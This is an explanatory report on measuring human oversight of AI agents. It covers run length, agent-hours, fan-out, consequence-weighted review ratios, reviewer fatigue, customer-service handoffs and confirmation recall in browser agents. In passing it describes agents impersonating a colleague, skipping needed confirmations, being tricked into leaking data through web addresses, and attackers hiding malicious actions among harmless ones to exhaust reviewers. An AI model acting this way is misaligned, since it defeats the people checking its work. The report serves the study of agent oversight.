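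Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of runs last more than four hours and has a log of ten runs. Six have ended, two after one hour, two after two hours, one after four hours and one after six. The other four are still going, after three, five, eight and eight hours. Using only the finished runs gives one in six, or 17%. Counting the unfinished runs at their current length gives four in ten, or 40%.

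The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study:

share of runs longer than *t* = product, over each time up to *t* at which a run ended, of (1 − runs that ended then ÷ runs still under observation just before)

Six of the ten runs (60%) lasted more than two hours. One of those six had been running for only three hours when the data ended, so it is unknown whether it lasted more than four. Of the other five, four (80%) did. The estimated share of runs that last more than four hours is therefore 60% × 80%, or 48%.

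The method assumes that unfinished runs would have ended in much the same way as the others. This is reasonable for runs that were still going when the data was exported, but less so for runs that a person interrupted, because people probably interrupt the runs that are going badly. Interrupted runs count as unfinished only if the analyst wants to know how long the agent would have continued alone. If the analyst is measuring how long the agent ran before someone stepped in, the interruption is simply the end of the run.

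### Elapsed time, task time and agent-hours

Reports of agents "working for hours" can refer to three different durations. Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a program to a newer version of its programming language. The agent works for 40 minutes and starts three subagents, which work for 30 minutes each during that time. A skilled person would have needed six hours.

| Duration | What it measures | This job |
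|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time on the clock from start to finish | 40 minutes |
| Human task time | How long a person would take to do the same work | 6 hours |
| Agent-hours | Working time added up across all agents | 2 hours 10 minutes |

The time a task takes a person differs from the time an agent spends running, though people often confuse the two. The research organisation METR publishes a "time horizon" for each AI model, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours to more than 20. METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long the model can work independently, and that models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 25.6% of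 sampled individual Codex users sent at least one request in May 2026 that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, but this does not mean that Codex ran for eight hours on any of those requests.

A person can accumulate more than 24 agent-hours in a day by running several agents at once. According to Johnston and colleagues, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 agent-hours on June 11, 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 a day. Three agents running almost around the clock would produce that total, as would 24 agents running for about three hours each. Agent-hours therefore measure how much work there is to oversee, but not how long any agent ran without a person.

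Johnston and colleagues assign a turn's whole duration to the day it began. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Johnston and colleagues' rule would count all seven hours towards the first day. An analyst comparing agent-hours with each day's human attention would therefore need to split overnight runs at midnight or compare weekly totals.

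### Neglect time and fan-out

Roboticists studied how many machines one person can supervise more than 20 years ago. In the work by Olsen and Goodrich described earlier, a robot's neglect time (NT) ends when its performance falls below an acceptable level. They combined it with interaction effort (IE), roughly the time the person spends dealing with the robot, to calculate the share of the person's attention that one robot demands:

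robot attention demand = IE ÷ (IE + NT)

Fan-out (FO), the number of robots one person can operate at once, is the inverse:

FO = (IE + NT) ÷ IE

Neglect time proved hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, placed simulated robots at random points in a maze and timed how long each kept making progress. This overestimated how long people actually left robots alone. Users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and set short goals because they didn't trust it to get around obstacles. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

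FO = AT ÷ IT

AT = O × IT + NT

IT is interaction time, and O is the share of that time when the robot is active. If the robot keeps moving while the person instructs it, O is 1 and the formula gives the same fan-out as Olsen and Goodrich's. Turn duration in Claude Code is closer to activity time than to neglect time, because a developer may watch the whole turn.

In a test of the formula, eight people competed for prizes by guiding up to 18 simulated robots through mazes. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and the most capable planned a route around the obstacles they could detect. Activity time averaged 4.4 for the simplest robots and 14.4 for the most capable, and fan-out was 1.5 and 5.1. Dividing activity time by fan-out gave about 3 in both cases. This supports the formula, because the controls were identical and so interaction effort should have stayed the same.

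### How speed shortens runs

Olsen and Wood also varied the robots' speed. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their activity time from 7.2 to 3.3 and their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9. The faster robots were just as capable but reached the next obstacle sooner.

A faster language model also shortens runs, although the agent may need no more human attention. Anthropic has offered a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast with the same model. Suppose an agent spends 30 minutes of a 45-minute run generating text and 15 minutes waiting for tests, and a developer then reviews the result for five minutes. In the faster mode, generating the text takes 12 minutes and the whole run takes 27. The developer's attention per agent-hour rises from 6.7 to 11.1 minutes, even though the agent's actions and the developer's review are the same.

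Attention per action doesn't change in this example, so reporting run length in actions as well as minutes is more informative. Dividing the work among subagents creates a similar problem, because it shortens the run in minutes without reducing the amount to check.

### Where software agents break the robot formulas

The simulated robots stopped when they were stuck, and the person could see that they had stopped. A software agent can keep running commands while working on the wrong problem, so its log can show activity long after it has stopped doing useful work. Olsen and Goodrich noted a milder form of this problem in robots that moved quickly towards a target but into a dead end. The simulated robots also never crashed, so leaving one alone for too long wasted time but did no damage.

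The formulas also treat interaction time as separate from run length. In the maze, touching a target completed the task and nobody had to inspect the result. A coding agent that works for longer usually produces more to review. If instructing an agent takes five minutes and reviewing its work takes 15 minutes per agent-hour, then:

FO = AT ÷ (5 + 0.25 × AT), with AT in minutes

Fan-out is 3 for one-hour runs and 3.7 for four-hour runs. It stays below 4 however long the agents run, unless the developer reviews faster or reviews less.

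Software agents can also depend on one another, for example when two of them edit the same file. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots even when the robots were independent, because the person has to choose which one to attend to and remember what it was doing. Developers who run agents in parallel report something similar. Three sessions at once was the most common arrangement among the 14 experienced developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot*. One developer who ran five or six sessions described almost constantly answering questions and redirecting agents.

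*ParallelPilot* then tested a dashboard for managing several sessions. Sixteen developers completed tasks 63% faster with it and supervised about one more agent at peak, but they did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting agents. Fan-out therefore measures productivity, and a higher number doesn't mean that the person can correct each agent as well as before.

A developer can start more agents than their fan-out, the number they can supervise at once. When a robot operator is overloaded, the idle robots make it obvious, but software agents can keep producing work unattended. A count of running agents may therefore exceed the developer's fan-out.

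### One developer with four agents

Suppose a developer spends 90 minutes a day overseeing agents, first with one agent and later with four. Every run lasts 15 minutes in both periods.

| Per day | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human attention | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Agent-hours | 3 | 24 |
| Agent actions | 600 | 4,800 |
| Runs | 12 | 96 |
| **Attention per agent-hour** | 30 minutes | 3.75 minutes |
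| **Attention per action** | 9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| **Attention per run** | 7.5 minutes | 56 seconds |

Attention per action falls by almost 90%, but every percentile of run length, including the median, stays the same. The developer would need 12 hours a day to give 24 agent-hours the original level of attention. The fan-out formula gives a limit of two agents (15 minutes of activity divided by 7.5 minutes of interaction), so the developer has started twice as many as one person could supervise at that level, even with no other work to do.

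Running agents in parallel was common inside OpenAI but not elsewhere. In the week before June 11, 2026, Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had at least five agents running at once at some point. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never had two running together. These are weekly peaks, and an overlap of 30 seconds was enough to count. The average number running is a better guide to workload:

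average agents running = agent-hours ÷ hours during which at least one agent was running

If the developer's four agents all work during the same six hours, the average is 24 ÷ 6, or four.

### Scheduled and background agents

The turn and agent-hour figures above exclude agents that start without a person. Anthropic measured turns only in interactive sessions, Johnston and colleagues excluded batch scripts from agent-hours, and Baumann and colleagues filtered out data that appeared to come from bots. These exclusions make sense in studies of how people use agents, but an oversight ratio with the same exclusions leaves out some of the least supervised work.

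With Claude Code's scheduled tasks, for example, a user saves a prompt once, and the task then runs on Anthropic's servers at set times, when another program calls it, or when something happens in a GitHub repository. New runs normally use the automated reviewer, though they can still stop and wait for a person. Anthropic specifies that the saved prompt is not live user input and can't count as approval for anything the agent does during the run. A log also shouldn't count the prompt as a new human decision each time the task runs.

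Suppose a developer schedules an agent to sort new bug reports every hour, and each run takes ten minutes. In 30 days the agent completes 720 runs, or 120 agent-hours. If nobody opens any of the runs, it has worked for a month without human review, though its longest run was ten minutes. The useful measure is the time between human reviews, counted across runs. Unfinished intervals matter too, because a task that nobody has reviewed has no completed interval to average.

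The status of a scheduled run can't replace a review of its transcript. Anthropic explains that "Succeeded" means the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure, and that work Claude couldn't complete appears only in the transcript. Scheduled runs can also look like human activity in outside records, because the agent's code changes and messages appear under the user's own GitHub and Slack accounts. Telling the two apart requires the agent's log to record whether a person, a schedule, another program or an event started each run.

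## Weighting oversight by the consequence of each action

The measures described so far count every agent action, or every minute of agent work, equally. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 files and deletes one customer database. Someone who checks every read but misses the deletion has reviewed 99.9% of the actions, while someone who checks and stops only the deletion has reviewed 0.1% but prevented the only serious harm. A consequence weight corrects this by counting an action more when its possible harm is larger or harder to undo.

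### What a weight should reflect

How much harm an action could do is separate from how hard it is to undo. Deleting a temporary file may be harmless even if the file can't be recovered, while switching off a hospital's booking system for an hour may hurt people even though the system is easy to switch back on. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, lists both among the factors that determine the impact of an agent's mistake, along with whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can access outside systems, and whether it can change data or only read it.

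*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of reversibility: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. Even with an undo command, an action is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state, the agent or its user has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

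The last condition is one reason to give more weight to actions that reach beyond the user's own systems. A sender can delete a message, but the recipient may already have read it. These actions may also harm people who never agreed to the agent's use, and the weight should include their losses.

An error that stays hidden longer usually does more damage. A broken test shows up in seconds, while a wrong account number in a supplier's record may go unnoticed until a payment goes missing. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, singles out high-consequence cases in which harm may begin before anyone detects the error. Delay can also make an action harder to undo. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after someone else had edited it, they erased those edits every time.

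One way to combine these properties is to estimate the total damage from a wrong action in a single unit, such as minutes of work. The total includes harm done before anyone discovers the mistake, the work of repairing it, and losses that nobody can repair. If the estimate is five minutes for a bad file edit, 50 for a bad package installation and 5,000 (about two working weeks) for a deleted database, the weights are 1, 10 and 1,000.

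An action's weight should depend on its setting, because the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another, as Gomes and McPeak point out. Even closing a browser tab can have different consequences. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor.

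Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts its internal IT requests in a similar way, according to IMDA. It scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. The agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of requests, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. Feasibility of review is useful for designing a process but should not affect a consequence weight, because being hard to check does not make an action less dangerous. The lowest tier includes password resets, which Dayos considers fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it again can't undo what the impostor has already read.

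### Calculating the weighted ratio

The weighted ratio divides the weight of the actions that people reviewed by the weight of all actions:

weighted ratio = reviewed weight ÷ total weight

A review should count only if it could still have prevented or repaired the harm. Reading a file edit the next day may count, but a person must decide on an irreversible action before it runs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly concludes that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards does not meet legal duties if it leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

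Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions in each of two months, with the same mix of work.

| Type of action | Number | Weight | Reviewed in month A | Reviewed in month B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 9,000 | 1 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Network or installation | 900 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Irreversible | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 40 |
| **Plain ratio** | | | 6.8% | 21.3% |
| **Weighted ratio** | | | 77% | 36% |

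The total weight is 118,000 in both months. People reviewed 91,400 of it in month A and 42,900 in month B. In month B they reviewed 1,500 more reversible actions, which more than tripled the plain ratio, but 50 fewer irreversible ones, which cut the weighted ratio by more than half.

The second result depends on the weights, as the same reviews show under other choices.

| Weights (reversible, network, irreversible) | Month A | Month B |
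|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 7% | 21% |
| 1, 4, 10 | 13% | 20% |
| 1, 10, 30 | 20% | 20% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 37% | 25% |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 77% | 36% |
| 1, 100, 1,000 | 50% | 26% |
| 1, 10, 10,000 | 89% | 40% |

The team reviewed 1,500 more reversible actions and 50 fewer irreversible ones, so the break-even point is where an irreversible action counts 30 times as much as a reversible one. At any higher weight, oversight got worse. The weight given to network actions changes both ratios but not which is larger, because people reviewed 90 of those actions in each month.

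A team can therefore agree on the direction of a change without agreeing on exact weights. It should choose the weights before it sees the results, then publish the weights and the break-even point. It should also publish the reviewed share of each action type, which needs no weights. Here, the share rose from 6% to 22% for reversible actions, stayed at 10% for network actions, and fell from 90% to 40% for irreversible ones.

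### Anthropic's estimates of risk and human involvement

The largest published attempt to measure consequence and oversight together is Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy. Claude rated the risk of each sampled API tool call from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). It also rated autonomy from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

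| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that leaks access keys inside a normal software feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Running automatic checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most calls were low-risk, and few groups combined high risk with high autonomy. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest groups, including many of the apparent data thefts, were security evaluations.

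The estimates given earlier also came from Claude: 0.8% of calls were irreversible (such as sending an email to a customer), 80% had at least one safeguard, and 73% had a person involved in some way. The share with a person involved ranged from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

These figures don't show whether people were involved in the calls that mattered most. With a weight of 1,000 for each irreversible call and 1 for every other call, the overall 73% would correspond to a weighted ratio of 97% if people were involved in all the irreversible calls and 8% if they were involved in none.

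Complexity can't replace consequence in this calculation. Writing a compiler, one of Anthropic's examples of a complex task, may endanger nobody, while deleting a database can take one short command. The gap between 87% and 67% therefore shows that people were less involved in complex work, but not whether that work was more dangerous.

### What model-made scores can support

Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each risk level, so Claude could consider dangers that nobody had listed in advance, but Anthropic treats the scores as comparative, not as precise measurements. They can be used to compare how risky different groups of actions look. If the scoring model and its instructions stay the same, they can also help track whether an agent's work is becoming riskier.

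These scores can't serve directly as consequence weights. A score of 6 doesn't mean twice the harm of a score of 3, and a scale that ends at 10 can't make one action count more than ten times as much as another. In the two-month example, using them as weights would make month B look better, because the break-even point is 30.

Group averages can also hide rare dangers. If 99 calls score 1 and one scores 10, the average is 1.09. The score also depends on the information available to the model. Cryptocurrency trades are hard to undo, yet their average risk score was lower than that of software fixes. Claude may have treated the sums as small or the trades as simulated, but the published scores don't include an explanation.

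Fixed reference points make a score easier to check. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for managing agent risk, rates impact as 1 for looking up information, 5 for advising a person who makes important decisions, and 10 for direct access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. The manager responsible for the business line assigns the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. This scale would need to change before use in an oversight ratio, because its top level already depends on the absence of human confirmation. If adding a confirmation lowered an action's weight, the ratio would count that confirmation twice, once as oversight and once as reduced impact.

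Another option is to use workers' own ratings of the stakes. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, matched 177,436 publicly available agent tools to occupations and took the stakes of each occupation from a US survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. An AI model matched the tools to occupations but did not rate the stakes. Because the ratings apply to whole occupations, a harmless lookup tool for a high-stakes job can score higher than a dangerous tool for a low-stakes one.

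Stein also found that the share of downloads going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads measure installations rather than actions, but if agents' use of tools has shifted similarly, the average weight of an action has probably risen too, and a constant number of reviews per 1,000 actions now covers less of what could go wrong.

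Human judgement is also an imperfect standard for these labels. Sufi, with AI assistance, rated the reversibility of 148 tools that Waghmare and Sufi had already classified in a draft list, and only 75 ratings matched the draft. The two researchers attribute some of the differences to assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Anyone assigning weights should write those assumptions down.

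### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Weighting each action separately misses harm that comes from a combination of actions. An agent might read a password file, copy its contents into a web page's code and publish the page. Reading a file and publishing a page are each routine, but together they expose the password. Order also matters, since publishing the page before reading the file would leak nothing.

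*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a milder case from a simulated software company. An agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer could have approved either as minor, and the task would still have failed.

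The harness can raise an action's weight based on what came before it. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any step capable of sending data outside as irreversible once the agent has read data in the same session, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded test runs. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. It flagged the 11 additional actions because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added only nine approval requests to 1,895. The test did not measure whether anyone would have refused approval.

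Harm can also accumulate when no two steps are dangerous together. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harm that develops through many decisions, with no single event that makes the process visible. For example, an agent that issues 200 refunds of $50 spends $10,000 without making one large payment. A log can reveal this if it keeps running totals of money spent, records exported or permissions granted. When a total passes a limit, the next action should be weighted by the whole total.

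An early error can also spread through later steps. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads an agent to order too much or too little. If the stock check were given a low weight because it changes nothing, oversight of that step would count for little, even though it is the best point to catch the mistake.

### Rare actions that dominate the total

In the two-month example, irreversible actions are 1% of all actions but 85% of the total weight. Weighting is meant to do this, but it also makes the ratio sensitive to a few labels. Suppose 45 of the 9,000 actions marked reversible in month A (one in 200) were actually irreversible, and people had reviewed them at the same low rate as the rest. The true weighted ratio would then be about 58% instead of 77%.

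A single extreme action can have an even larger effect. If the agents in month A had also proposed deleting the company's main database, an action with a weight of 100,000, the ratio would be 88% with human review of that proposal and 42% without it. Readers could learn little from either figure about oversight of the month's other 10,000 actions.

It is better to list the few heaviest actions individually, with the decision on each, and calculate the ratio for the rest. Capping the weight would also make the ratio steadier, but only by understating how much the deletion matters. Teams with only a few irreversible actions a month should also combine several months, because with five such actions, one missed review changes the reviewed share by 20 percentage points.

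### Attention as a limited budget

A review also uses up attention that a later, more dangerous action may need. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled this with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Of these, 42 were labelled as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An automated guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent those at or above a chosen threshold to a person.

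Turan first compared thresholds by penalty, assuming that the person never erred. The penalty was 1 for asking about a safe action, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked. The policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost everything. Turan notes that this result depends on the 50-to-1 ratio, which was chosen rather than measured.

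The second simulation added fatigue. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have answered *C* requests, and then becomes less reliable:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (requests answered − *C*)

With *C* at 25, the reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions falls to 60% by the 45th request and is 20% from the 65th onwards. Asking the reviewer more often catches more of the guard's mistakes but tires the reviewer sooner.

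| Requests before fatigue begins | Share of actions sent to the person at the best threshold | Dangerous actions missed at that threshold | Dangerous actions missed when the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard requested human approval for 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard requested approval for 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 it succeeded as often as it did against the stricter guard.

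Turan simulated the reviewers, so these results depend on an assumed pattern of fatigue and don't measure how people behave. If *C* were 125 or more, asking about every action would catch everything. The assumed reviewer also performs far better than the people in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, who refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Their refusal rate was lower after 50 prompts, which matches the direction of the decline in the model.

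The best shares, 64% and 72%, shouldn't guide a real team, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, while nearly all of a coding agent's ordinary actions are harmless. The labels were also disputable. When AI models played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

The more useful idea is to ask where the next review would prevent the most harm:

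value of a review = consequence weight × chance the action is wrong × chance the reviewer catches it

An irreversible action with a weight of 1,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong deserves as much attention as an installation with a weight of 10 and a 1-in-10 chance of being wrong, if the reviewer is equally good at reviewing both. In month B of the earlier example, moving 50 of the 2,130 reviews from reversible to irreversible actions would raise the weighted ratio from 36% to 79%.

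The budget also limits how many false alarms a team can handle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million. One person reviewing 100 a day would need 100 days to clear them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person and level of risk. If requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents, pause less important ones or add reviewers.

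Agents can also work within a budget for their own questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested this on customer-service and shopping tasks, also with simulated users. It found that budgets reduced the demand on users' attention and gave better overall results than unrestricted asking once that demand was taken into account.

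## Handoffs and confirmations in customer-service, browser and computer-use agents

Most published figures on human oversight describe coding agents. But companies also use agents to answer customers, and people use them to shop, send email and operate desktop programs. These agents more often affect people outside the user's systems, so some measures used for coding agents have to change.

### Handoff, containment and resolution rates

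A customer-service agent answers people who contact a company. It may look up an order, issue a refund or change an address, and it can hand a case over to a member of staff. Three rates describe what happens to the cases:

handoff rate = cases passed to staff ÷ all cases

containment rate = cases that never reach staff ÷ all cases

resolution rate = cases solved ÷ all cases

Containment can rise while resolution falls. Suppose a company gets 1,000 cases a month and, between March and June, moves the option to speak to a person several menus deeper.

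| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solved the case alone | 500 | 520 |
| Customer gave up without reaching staff | 100 | 280 |
| Staff took over and solved the case | 360 | 180 |
| Staff took over but could not solve it | 40 | 20 |
| **Handoff rate** | 40% | 20% |
| **Containment rate** | 60% | 80% |
| **Resolution rate** | 86% | 70% |

The agent solved only 20 more cases in June than in March, while 180 more customers gave up. A company that published only its containment rate would appear to have a much better agent.

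The resolution rate can mislead too, because satisfied and frustrated customers may both close the chat without saying anything. If the company counts every silent exit as a solved case, its resolution rate rises from 96% to 98%. To tell them apart, it could ask a random sample of customers whether their problem was solved, and count how many customers return with the same problem within a week. The count should cover every channel, because someone who abandons the chat and then phones would otherwise appear as one contained case and one unrelated call.

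Companies also need to state which cases they include. If a rule sends 100 of June's cases straight to staff and the company leaves them out of the count, containment rises from 80% to 89% even though the agent did nothing differently.

### Who oversees a customer-service agent

Company staff oversee a customer-service agent by setting refund limits, approving exceptions, reading transcripts and taking over difficult cases. The customer talking to the agent is not an overseer, because customers can't see the company's rules or change the agent's permissions, and some want things the company would refuse, such as a refund they aren't owed. If the agent asks "Shall I cancel your order?", a "yes" confirms that the customer wants to cancel, but not that the company should agree to it.

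Every customer-service conversation includes a customer, so a classifier that checks only for a person will count every conversation as having human involvement, even if no employee ever sees the case.

A handoff isn't quite oversight either, because the employee does the work in the agent's place. In June, the agent handed 200 of its 1,000 cases to staff, but the handoff rate doesn't show whether anyone checked the other 800. For those, the company needs to measure what share of the agent's consequential actions staff reviewed. If the agent issued 150 refunds, and staff approved 30 beforehand and read the records of another 15 later, they reviewed 20% before payment and 30% in total.

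The company should also look for missed handoffs, which are cases the agent kept even though the company's rules required it to pass them on. Suppose staff read a random 100 of the 800 contained cases and find six missed handoffs, such as a customer who reported an injury from a product. That suggests about 48 in all. If 152 of the 200 actual handoffs were necessary, then 200 cases (152 + 48) needed a person, and the agent missed 24% of them. A lower handoff rate is an improvement only if this percentage does not rise.

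### How browser and computer-use agents involve a person

A browser agent operates websites, and a computer-use agent can also operate other programs. Many read screenshots and use a cursor and keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early browser agent, released in January 2025, that could order groceries or book tickets.

Operator's main safeguard was the confirmation, a request for the user's agreement just before the agent completes an action such as making a purchase or sending a message. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator drafts an email asking for a password reset, names the recipient and asks whether to send it.

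A confirmation often depends on the model rather than the harness, even though it may look like a coding agent's permission prompt. In a coding agent, the harness can read a command and hold it until someone approves. An agent that works from screenshots may request only a click at a certain point on the screen, and the harness can't easily distinguish a harmless link from a "Buy" button. OpenAI trained the model itself to recognise when to ask for confirmation, so no prompt appears if the model fails to do so.

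The content of the confirmation also matters. AARP recalls an early failure in which Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A user could carefully read a confirmation that named the eggs but not the total and still approve such a purchase.

OpenAI's Operator handed control of the browser to the user for entering passwords and payment details, a state OpenAI called takeover mode. Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user entered. This protected the user's secrets, but it means an analyst can count and time takeovers without being able to see what the person did. Takeovers per task can also fall for reasons unrelated to attention. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's always-on personal agents, called dots, can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Each such sign-in removes a takeover, along with a moment when the user would have been looking at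 the page.

On some sites, OpenAI required users to supervise Operator in watch mode, which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar rule for Operator's successor: once the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as an email or bank account, the rule applied for the rest of the task. Because the pause is automatic, the user should be present for nearly all of the agent's time on these sites. How often the agent paused and how often the user corrected it while watching are therefore more informative measures than time present. Even so, a user can keep the page open and active without paying attention.

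Watch mode is poorly suited to agents meant to work while their users are away. OpenAI lets users schedule recurring tasks for ChatGPT agent, and a task that reached a site that requires watch mode at night would presumably have to wait until morning.

Products can also ask for approval once for each app or website. As of May 2026, requests to visit a new website in OpenAI's Codex could go to the automated reviewer, but requests to operate a desktop app still went to the user. Like a saved rule in a coding agent, one approval of either kind can cover many actions, such as every message the agent sends from the user's mail program.

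An attacker can trick an agent into putting private data in a web address and opening it. OpenAI describes a narrower check for this risk, which compares each address with an index of public ones. The agent can open an address in the index without asking. If the address isn't in the index, either the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning before the address is opened.

### Missed and needless confirmations

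An agent can fail to ask when it should, or ask when it has no need to. Both errors require a written policy that defines which actions need a confirmation:

missed-confirmation rate = needed confirmations the agent did not request ÷ actions that needed one

needless-confirmation rate = confirmations requested without need ÷ actions that did not need one

The share of needed confirmations that the agent does request is its confirmation recall, which equals 100% minus the missed rate.

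Suppose testers give an agent 500 tasks, each ending in one final action. The policy requires confirmation for 100 of these actions, such as making a purchase or sending a message, but not for the other 400, such as saving a draft. The testers then run the same tasks with an agent whose instructions make it more cautious.

| | Original agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a confirmation, agent asked | 92 | 98 |
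| Needed a confirmation, agent did not ask | 8 | 2 |
| Needed none, agent asked | 40 | 160 |
| Needed none, agent did not ask | 360 | 240 |
| **Missed-confirmation rate** | 8% | 2% |
| **Needless-confirmation rate** | 10% | 40% |
| **Share of all confirmations that were needless** | 30% | 62% |

The cautious agent avoids six misses but makes 120 extra interruptions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the six actions could damage (their consequence weights) and on how much the extra requests add to approval fatigue.

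In everyday use, needless confirmations would make up a larger share of all confirmations than in the test, because fewer actions need one. If only 20 of every 1,000 final actions need confirmation, the original agent asks before about 18 of those and about 98 of the others. About five in six of its confirmations are then needless, even though both error rates are the same as in the test. An operator should therefore sample ordinary tasks to learn how users experience the agent, but a test for rare dangers needs more actions that require confirmation.

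### What OpenAI's confirmation tests found

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Its average confirmation recall, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which it asked, was 92%. If every task counted equally, Operator failed to ask in about 49 of them. The published result doesn't include how often Operator asked unnecessarily, and an agent that asked before every click would have scored 100%.

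OpenAI also ran Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. The agent made 13 mistakes, and a user could reverse eight of them within minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: an email sent to the wrong person, email labels wrongly removed in bulk (twice), a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order.

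According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That seems optimistic, because a confirmation prevents harm only if the user notices the mistake:

share of mistakes stopped = share the agent asks about × share of those the user catches

With a recall of 92%, confirmations would stop 90% of Operator's mistakes only if users caught about 98% of the ones they were asked to confirm. In the overreach experiment described earlier, people who answered plain-language prompts blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far. At that rate, confirmations would stop about 55% of Operator's mistakes. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test of coding prompts, they would stop about 13%. Neither experiment involved shopping or email, and users may spot a wrong recipient more easily than a dangerous command. Still, the model's recall alone doesn't measure how much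 harm confirmations prevent, because that also depends on how many mistakes users catch.

OpenAI has published similar scores for later models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the 2026 figures as fractions, and they appear to measure the same thing as confirmation recall.

| Model | Card published | General confirmations | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
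| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | July 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The models nearly always asked before the most serious actions. For general confirmations, recall has hardly changed in 18 months. Part of the remaining gap may be test error, since OpenAI cautioned that the 91% for ChatGPT agent was an underestimate because many apparent failures were wrongly marked. The tests may also have changed between system cards. OpenAI does not say how many test cases the 2026 scores are based on, so the drop from 100% to 98% for financial transactions could be chance.

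OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports less reassuring results from harder tests, in which models worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management programs. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each task had a safe solution. It ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions that list when the agent must stop and get approval.

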